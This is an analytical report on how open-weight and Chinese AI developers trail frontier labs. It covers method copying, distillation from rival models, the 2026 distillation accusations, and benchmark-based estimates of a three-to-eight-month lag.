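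### The tenfold gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) is the fullest attempt to work out how poorer developers keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. These budgets also cover experiments and serving customers, so they don't mean that Anthropic used ten times as much compute to train any one model.

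A developer with less compute can try to make up for it by inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or using the leaders' models. Epoch AI judges each approach by whether it helps that developer more than it helps the leaders. Suppose one company has 100 units of compute and another has 10. An algorithm that doubles both companies' efficiency gives them the equivalent of 200 and 20 units, which is still a tenfold gap. A shortcut that triples only the second company's efficiency gives them the equivalent of 100 and 30.

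Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers invent faster. Scarcity may push them to take risks on efficient designs, and DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm shows that they do good research. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a richer company can test more ideas, and the biggest improvements tend to help more at larger scale. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

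Lambert came to a similar view after visiting most of China's main laboratories in the spring of 2026. He told Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, that these companies are good at "fast-following", meaning that once someone has shown that a new kind of model works, they try to build the best and cheapest version. He expected OpenAI to keep introducing new kinds of model.

### Learning how a rival trains

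A developer can learn a rival's method by reading its papers, hiring its staff or reconstructing it from the little that is public. One of the best examples of reconstruction involves AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that won CASP14, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, in late 2020. Outsiders knew that the system predicted a protein's structure directly from the sequences of related proteins, used attention, and had a component suited to handling three-dimensional shapes. They didn't know its exact architecture, loss functions or training techniques.

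A small academic team built its own system, RoseTTAFold, and published it about seven months later, on the same day that DeepMind published its full method. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted and real shapes match, and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the academics used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of DeepMind's 3 × 10²¹. Knowing the outline of DeepMind's method, and that it worked, was enough for them to come within about ten points of AlphaFold 2. The details that DeepMind had held back probably account for much of that gap.

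Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 and released hardly any information about its training. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and several other laboratories soon had reasoning models too. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculates that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, so DeepSeek may have needed only a tenth as much compute. That ratio is unreliable because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training, and because it depends on Epoch AI's indirect estimate of GPT-4o's compute. There is much better evidence for how quickly DeepSeek copied o1 than for how much compute it saved.

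Knowing a method also doesn't guarantee that a developer can use it quickly. Without a published recipe, DeepSeek took four months from o1's release, though it may have started work earlier. The Allen Institute had DeepSeek's published recipe and took about ten months to release Olmo 3. In the Interconnects conversation about recipes, Timbers told Lambert that this was a respectable time for a new model.

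It is less certain that DeepSeek relied on reconstruction alone. Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026) that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces, the working that OpenAI's models normally hide from users. DeepSeek's best defence is R1-Zero, which learned to reason by RL alone. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which had seen no reasoning traces when its RL began, is further evidence that a developer can reproduce the method without a rival's outputs.

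#### Open releases and bought data

Methods spread more easily among open-weight developers because anyone can read their reports and inspect their models. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert's observation that some Chinese companies began building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success. Many got close to the best open models in just six months.

AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports claims of an even closer dependence. People in the Chinese industry said that Moonshot had based Kimi K2.5 on the design of DeepSeek-V3, and that Zhipu had based GLM-5 on V3.2. One said that months of experiments could produce less than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. These anecdotes are unverified, and the newsletter adds that the companies do a lot of work of their own. Moonshot trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, and Zhipu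 built its own software for RL.

Lambert, however, heard that other laboratories test DeepSeek's published ideas and find that some don't improve their own models, because each company designs for its own data, chips and customers. Some researchers thought DeepSeek-V4's design was needlessly intricate. The uneven results fit the trials by Xiaomi, Microsoft and Nvidia, in which the same detail could matter much more in one system than in another.

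Training data may also pass from one developer to another after a delay. AI Proem's contacts described a leading laboratory paying around $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples, with one or two months of exclusive use. Afterwards, Chinese companies could allegedly buy part of the set for $1–2 million. Shao told Lambert that the exclusive period was two or three months and the resale price a tenth or a twentieth of the original. Lambert had heard Chinese researchers complain that commercial data was poor and that they had little access to it, so the trade may be smaller than these accounts suggest. Where it does happen, developers share data as well as methods, and their models may become more alike than we would expect from their technical reports.

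#### Who gains from copying

Epoch AI accepts that methods spread but doubts that this could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A developer that fully understood a new closed model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. In that time, the leader's effective compute would grow by a factor of about 1.8 if it grows tenfold a year, as Amodei's rough figures imply. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed the cost of finding out what works.

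The leading developers also copy, by following the academic literature, studying open models and hiring researchers from poorer institutions. The exchange of published methods favours the closed laboratories, because OpenAI can read DeepSeek's reports but keeps its own private.

If good methods reach everyone at about the same time, compute determines who leads, as claimed in the thesis. But copying that helps everyone equally can't explain why developers with much less money stay only a few months behind. Either the gap in training compute is much smaller than the gap in total spending, or the followers get help that the leaders don't.

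### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation is the most likely source of such help. The word originally meant training one model to match another's probabilities for every possible next token. A rival usually can't do this with a closed model, which returns only text. If the model gives "therefore" a probability of 60% and "so" 30%, the rival sees only the word it picked, not the probabilities. People now mostly use the word for a simpler procedure, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and fine-tunes its own model to reproduce them.

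DeepSeek provided some of the clearest evidence of abilities passing between developers when it used R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The training set had 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, one pass through this text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a 32-billion-parameter model. That is roughly a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of R1's training compute, although it excludes the compute used to pretrain Qwen.

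| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek trained these student models by fine-tuning them without RL. The largest still came within about seven points of R1 on AIME, a mathematics contest. Anyone who saw only the scores might conclude that both models had gone through large-scale RL, so similar scores are poor evidence of a shared recipe.

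The table also shows that smaller students benefit less. The smallest model reaches 86% of R1's score on MATH, an easier set of competition problems, but only 36% of R1's score on AIME. On GPQA, a four-choice test, it scores only about nine points above guessing. The 32-billion-parameter student has nearly as many active parameters as R1 but scores nine points lower on GPQA. Part of the reason may be that R1 can store more knowledge in its 671 billion total parameters.

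#### How much compute it saves

To reach the same scores, the student models needed at least 100 times less pretraining compute than ordinary models on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA. Epoch AI is wary of such large reductions on a single test, because distillation can improve a narrow skill without improving much else, so it looked for models that had kept a broad range of abilities.

Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on how much distillation reduced the tokens it needed. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do quite a bit worse on some other tests.

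A saving in tokens or parameters doesn't translate directly into a saving in compute, but Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows the gap several-fold without closing a tenfold gap. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same range of abilities. Distilled models may also be better at popular tests than at other work, and OpenAI's mini models are often weak at recalling facts. The leading companies could also keep their strongest models from rivals.

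The need for RL also limits how much a developer can take from others, and this is probably the most important limit for the thesis. In RL a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute, as Lambert points out in Interconnects. A developer can't substitute a rival's attempts. It also can't easily use a rival's closed model as a teacher in multi-teacher on-policy distillation, because that method needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. A company that wants a leading reasoning model therefore still has to build RL environments and run RL itself.

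Fine-tuning a student model on a stronger teacher's answers can also make the student worse. Researchers have often been surprised to find that a particular teacher had this effect, and Lambert regards distilling well as a research problem in itself. But a student can sometimes surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

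Even so, a several-fold saving would matter a great deal. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be a year behind. If distillation made its compute go three times as far, the lag would fall to about six months. With compute going five times as far, the lag would be between three and four months, close to the average that Epoch AI has measured. A saving of the size Epoch AI suggests would therefore be large enough to explain the short lag, but this doesn't prove that distillation is the cause, because the tenfold gap is in total spending and the growth rate is a guess.

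Developers outside China also train on text from other developers' models. According to Sequoia Capital, the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but used text from Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. Thinking Machines, the Allen Institute and Nvidia all learned from open-weight models, whose developers had released them for others to use, while the 2026 dispute was about closed models.

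### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and a reply, and said they broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

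Most of the requests concerned coding, tool use and reasoning over long tasks. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that Claude acted as a reward model for RL. If so, DeepSeek would have been following the shared recipe by running RL on its own model's attempts, but using a rival's model to grade them.

Anthropic said that it had "high confidence" in its attributions, citing request metadata, evidence about infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by other companies. Outsiders can't check the attributions because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which suggests that it valued training on the latest Claude's outputs.

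Anthropic also wrote that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The counts can't establish that, because they measure how much text the companies collected, not how much it improved their models. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it supports American export controls on advanced chips and argued that China's progress should not count as evidence that the controls had failed.

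#### Lambert's assessment

Soon after the accusation, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. But at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. By comparison, the examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3 contained about 20 billion tokens.

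By the same method, DeepSeek collected an estimated 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. That isn't obviously negligible, because DeepSeek used about 4 billion to teach the Qwen students to reason. But the number of tokens is a crude measure of what a developer gained. The Qwen students had much more to learn from R1 than DeepSeek's own models had to learn from Claude, and some of DeepSeek's requests were for grading or for rewriting politically sensitive answers.

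Overall, Lambert did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training. Their published research showed that they had excellent RL systems, which they could not have got from Claude's answers. Lambert saw distillation largely as a way to buy compute. A company that can't get enough chips can pay to use someone else's model to generate and clean its data.

In May, Lambert told Shao that the biggest unknown was how the companies were using American models. Academics and small companies commonly pay for ordinary answers and train on them. Extracting the reasoning a model is meant to hide gives a rival much more useful material. Lambert wanted policymakers to stop using one word for both practices. He did not think the evidence Anthropic had provided by then showed industrial theft on a mass scale.

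#### The companies' replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusation. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Their article quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's AI industry.

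On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The fullest reply came from China's Ministry of Commerce, which the next day called the claims groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

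Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate method. The dispute is over whether these companies had permission and how much they took, which the ministry's general defence of the technique doesn't settle.

#### Larger numbers

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added cases from late 2025 to August 2026, one of which involved a model of its strongest class, Fable or Mythos. Anthropic now accused seven laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists minimum figures for five of them, which cover very different lengths of time. Dividing by the number of days makes them easier to compare:

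| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

If these figures are right, Lambert's early judgement about scale no longer holds. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its total in the February statement. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have collected between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, as much text as some developers use for a whole mid-training stage. The amount of new text is probably smaller, because each request in a long coding task may repeat much of the earlier text.

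The new cases also weaken the blog Interconnected's argument that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled because they were independent laboratories short of good data. Alibaba and Xiaomi are large companies, so a shortage specific to independent laboratories can't be the whole reason.

On 30 September, OpenAI too accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Even if the accusation is true, Moonshot didn't rely only on distilling rivals' models, since it trained Kimi K3's teacher models by RL. Timbers suspected that Chinese laboratories in general distil from leading closed models as well as from their own specialist models.

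None of these figures measures the effect on a finished model, and EconoTimes makes the same point about China's AI industry as a whole. Outsiders have looked for traces of distillation by comparing the words and phrases that each model overuses. One analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on text from OpenAI's models to training on text from Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek.

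ByteDance could be a useful comparison because it reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance is also much richer than Moonshot or Zhipu, and Lambert thinks it can keep up for longer because it has access to Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. If its models do well, that may only show that a company with enough compute doesn't need distillation.

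#### Anthropic's new defences

The defences that Anthropic described in October may provide a better test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these defences cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. According to EconoTimes, the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted through Anthropic's platform fell by a factor of 10 to 100. These are Anthropic's own measurements and cover only the activity it can detect.

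If distillation from Claude matters as much as Anthropic believes, the Chinese models that depended on it should fall further behind as their developers run out of text collected before the defences took effect. Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag in December is too early to test this, because developers could have trained the models available by then on that text. They can also switch to other teacher models, including open-weight ones, so even a steady lag in 2027 would not prove that distillation had never mattered.

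## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

On the usual indexes of general ability, the best open-weight models are about three to five months behind the best closed ones. On tests with private questions, they are closer to eight months behind. If closed developers have ten times as much compute, the thesis predicts a lag of five months to a year, depending on how quickly the frontier moves. An eight-month lag falls within that range, but a four-month lag is shorter than predicted and may need further explanation.

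### Computing a lag

In December 2026, Raschka measured the lag for each major open-weight release by counting the days between a publicly available closed model first matching or beating its score and its weights becoming public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The closed leader on that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

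| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

These five figures show no steady trend. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 84 days further behind than K3.1 Pro on 3 December.

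The measured lag depends on how it is counted. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own API since 23 October, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and counting from that day would cut the lag from 64 days to 52. The lag is also shortest when an open-weight model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better one appears, so averages over a whole period are longer.

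Closed models improve in jumps, so an open-weight model's score usually falls between those of two closed models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measures the lag from both. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3-Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when Moonshot announced it on 16 July. Raschka's rule measures only from the later closed model, which gives the shorter lag of 4.4 months.

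All these lags are measured backward from an open-weight model to the closed model it has matched. The forward-looking lag, which is the time open-weight models will take to reach today's closed frontier, can be much longer, and nobody can measure it until they get there. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which had come out 148 days before Kimi's weights. Someone who wanted an open-weight model as good as Fable 5 might have waited nearly five months, even though K3.1 Pro was only two months behind when it arrived.

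### What the indexes show

To compare models from different years, researchers need a scale that outlasts any single test, since models soon get nearly everything right on most tests. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis use item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. In its simplest form, the probability that a model solves a task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Fitting this formula to many models and tests at once puts them all on one scale, even if some of the models never took the same test. *AI Trends*, a page of charts from Artificial Analysis, describes the Progress Index that Raschka used as an estimate of this kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

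In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones on this index by an average of three months since January 2023. Its later estimate, for January to May 2026, was four months. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. It refitted the index many times to resampled data and treated the closed model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the fits.

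That rule favors open-weight models. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to outscore the closed one, the average lag would have been six months. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. The closed leader was 8 points ahead on average, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The four-month estimate is therefore near the low end of what the same data could support.

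Even so, four months is short by industry standards. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 has led the index for much longer than three months.

Mozilla reached a similar figure from quite different data. It used what it calls a simplified reproduction of an analysis by the research organisation METR, which estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it half the time. In Mozilla's fit, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, and a factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 doublings, so open-weight models lagged by about 4.4 months. The task length for open-weight models doubled faster, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap within a year if that pace continued.

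The choice of index can affect the measured gap more than the choice of rule. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it. Raschka puts the gap at about three months on the Progress Index, and on the ECI it was more than four. The Intelligence Index is an average of tests, weighted by Artificial Analysis. In July, 58% of the weight was on agentic tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 was good at. On FrontierMath's hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

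### A forecast for 3 December 2026

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, plotted the lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't take this forecast very seriously, and repeated the exercise for 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures. The average lag across them stayed at just under five months throughout the period. On coding, the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other measures it had grown moderately.

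On the forecast's target date, Raschka's figure was 93 days, which doesn't directly test the forecast because he used the Progress Index. On the Intelligence Index, the forecast briefly looked accurate. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models by early December, so the gap had not closed on either index.

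In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put Zhipu's new GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind closed models on the Intelligence Index. A month later, Kimi K3 was less than half as far behind. A few releases can change the lag this much in six weeks, so a trend line fitted to it is a poor guide to the future.

Fitting a different curve also gives a different answer. The analyst scaling01 used S-curves, because the Intelligence Index can't go above 100, and predicted that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. On the ECI, scaling01's trend lines never crossed. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a short online post, likewise found that the lag collapsed on the Intelligence Index but not on the ECI.

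### Tests that developers train for

Choosing training tasks that resemble popular tests, or failing to remove test questions from the training data, would raise a model's scores more than its general ability. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, the measured lag will be too short. Epoch AI acknowledges some evidence of this and says its index may understate the gap as a result.

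The best evidence comes from comparing benchmarks that have public questions with those that have private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, sets a series of score thresholds on each one and measures how long after the first closed model an open-weight model passes each threshold. The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

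These lags are longer than Raschka's partly because of the method. When an open-weight model passes several thresholds at once, the analysis counts a separate lag for each, starting from when a closed model first passed it. K3.1 Pro could therefore count as 148 days behind at Fable 5's level as well as 64 days behind at its own level. But the method is the same for both groups of tests, so it can't explain why the lag on private tests is almost twice as long.

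The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found an even larger difference when it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about level with closed models released two months earlier. On its own set of nine benchmarks, CAISI (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of the results were:

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
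|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating software between programming languages) | private | 78% | 60% | 44% |

The model scored close to its rivals on the public tests but far below them on the private ones. This looks like benchmark targeting, but the public tests are also easier, which could produce the same pattern. When one model scores 97% and another 100%, the test is too easy to reveal a large difference in ability. Results from a hard public test and an easy private one would help separate the two explanations.

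CAISI gave GPT-5.5 an overall score of 1,260 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 800, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that three tests produced most of this difference: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and a cybersecurity test that CAISI had run only in part for DeepSeek's model. They pointed out that the gap on the ECI had stayed between three and seven months since R1. They also criticised both organisations for testing models with simple software and a fixed token budget, when developers train their models to work inside more capable coding tools. Testing them this way probably understates what all the models can do, but it would distort the lag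 only if it held open-weight models back more than closed ones. Brand thinks the true gap is smaller than Lambert does.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which is good evidence that it didn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also ran the model on chips it rented itself and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score, so a technical fault is unlikely. People who test open-weight models through outside hosting companies sometimes get worse results without noticing.

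Private tests also have biases, some of which make the lag look too long. *How far behind are open models?* includes FrontierMath, but OpenAI funded that test and can see most of its problems. ARC-AGI-2's questions pass through the closed companies' servers during testing, so those companies could in principle have learned from them.

New and unusual tests may be fairer, since few developers will have prepared for them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones at interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both lags are longer than the four months Epoch AI found on its general index, but these skills are too narrow to establish how large the general lag is.

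### Models that are not yet public

Closed laboratories also use their models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's employees could use a model called Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic documentation cited by scaling01. Selected organisations got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the general public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after the internal release. By scaling01's conversion, Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI, and Fable 5 scores 160.

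This delay could add a lot to some of the lags. Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 when Amazon released it, or 280 days counting from 24 February. The internal version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic described in April, so 280 days is close to an upper limit for this case.

Open-weight developers also take time to release a model after training it, but probably less time than closed laboratories. Closed laboratories do more safety testing and have sometimes withheld their strongest models, while open-weight developers have more to gain from releasing quickly. The two delays therefore probably don't cancel out, but outsiders can't properly correct for the difference because neither side publishes when its training runs finish.

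### What users prefer

On the site Arena, people compare the work of two models and vote for the one they prefer. Kimi K3 debuted in first place there for front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites), ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so by this measure it had no lag in that skill. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that it also placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the broader text ranking.

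Votes partly reflect taste, and people can judge a web page at a glance but not a long financial analysis. According to Mozilla, Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3 in GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. By the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 41% at finding several pieces of information in a million-token text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%.

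The blogger thezvi, who judges models by use as well as by scores, estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a best guess of six. He thought Kimi K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practice, and noted that its benchmarks were run at maximum effort, usually with many more tokens than Fable or Sol would use on similar tests. This is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with the private tests, which also suggest that the usual indexes somewhat overstate the performance of open-weight models.

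### What the thesis predicts

If developers use the same methods and differ only in compute, the lag depends on *R*, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, and *G*, the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The formula is the one behind the thesis's two conclusions:

lag in years = ln *R* / ln *G*.

Amodei guesses that compute contributes threefold growth a year and better methods fourfold, so *G* = 12. With *R* = 10, the lag is 2.30 / 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

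The formula can also convert a lag into a compute ratio. Four months is a third of a year, and 12^(1/3) is about 2.3, so a four-month lag implies that the leader has only 2.3 times as much effective compute as the follower. If the real ratio is ten, there is a remaining factor of 4.4 to explain. The follower might be more efficient, it might have distilled the leader's models, or its test scores might overstate its ability.

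Benchmark targeting could account for much of this. If the lag is eight months, the apparent gap is 12^(2/3), or about 5.2, which leaves only a factor of 1.9 to explain.

The result depends heavily on *G*, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI's dashboard puts the growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. For better methods and data, the author of an Epoch AI newsletter post offers a personal best guess of tenfold, which gives *G* = 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixtyfold a year. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, that gives *G* = 300. For *R* = 10, the predictions are:

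| Yearly growth (compute × methods) | *G* | Predicted lag | Factor left to explain if the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 11 months | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 × 10 | 50 | 7 months | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 × 60 | 300 | 5 months | 1.5 | 0.2 |

A factor below one means the follower gets less out of its compute than the leader. With *G* = 50, a four-month lag suggests that open-weight developers have had help or work more efficiently, while an eight-month lag suggests that they are slightly less efficient.

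The bottom row is the least reliable. The sixtyfold estimate comes from the models that reached each score with the least compute, and some of them may have done so through distillation or training for the tests. Using that estimate in the formula would count any such gains as general progress, leaving little to explain. One reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong thought sixtyfold was too high but threefold too low. The fivefold growth in compute may not fit the recent past either, since compute grew little over the previous year, according to the same Epoch AI newsletter post. If compute had not grown and methods had improved tenfold, the predicted lag would be a year.

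The ratio *R* is also uncertain. The tenfold gap between Anthropic and its Chinese rivals was in total spending on compute. For individual training runs, Epoch AI lists 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, an estimate it labels speculative, and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, a ratio of about 11. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower on the ECI. If these figures are right, Moonshot got close to GPT-5 with far less compute than the formula predicts from Amodei's growth rates. But if the true ratio were three, the formula would predict a lag of about five months even with *G* = 12, and Kimi K2.5's result would not be unusual.

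A short lag therefore fits the thesis without proving it. A four-month lag could arise between two developers with the same recipe and similar training compute, or between a leader and a follower that has a weaker recipe and much less compute but learned from the leader's outputs. Averages also hide cases in which the richer company is behind. In July, Google trailed the Chinese developers on the Intelligence Index, according to scaling01, although it has far more compute than any of them. Amazon's Ergo was almost three months further behind than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon is much richer. These cases don't refute the thesis, because Google and Amazon don't have to spend their whole budgets on one model, but they show that a developer's total resources are a poor guide to how far behind it will be.

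## What happens when a new training method appears

New training methods have so far set developers apart for months at a time. In the clearest case, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, and an open-weight model had matched its scores by May 2025. Developers may therefore converge only in the periods between inventions. How long those periods last depends on how often someone invents an important method and whether the inventor can keep it secret.

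### Three eras

In August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras: early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning (2024 to 2025) and agentic (from 2025). For each era they chose a few tests, such as school mathematics for the first and command-line work for the third. They rescaled each test so the era's best result counted as 100, averaged the scores, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era. They concluded that this time had halved with each era.

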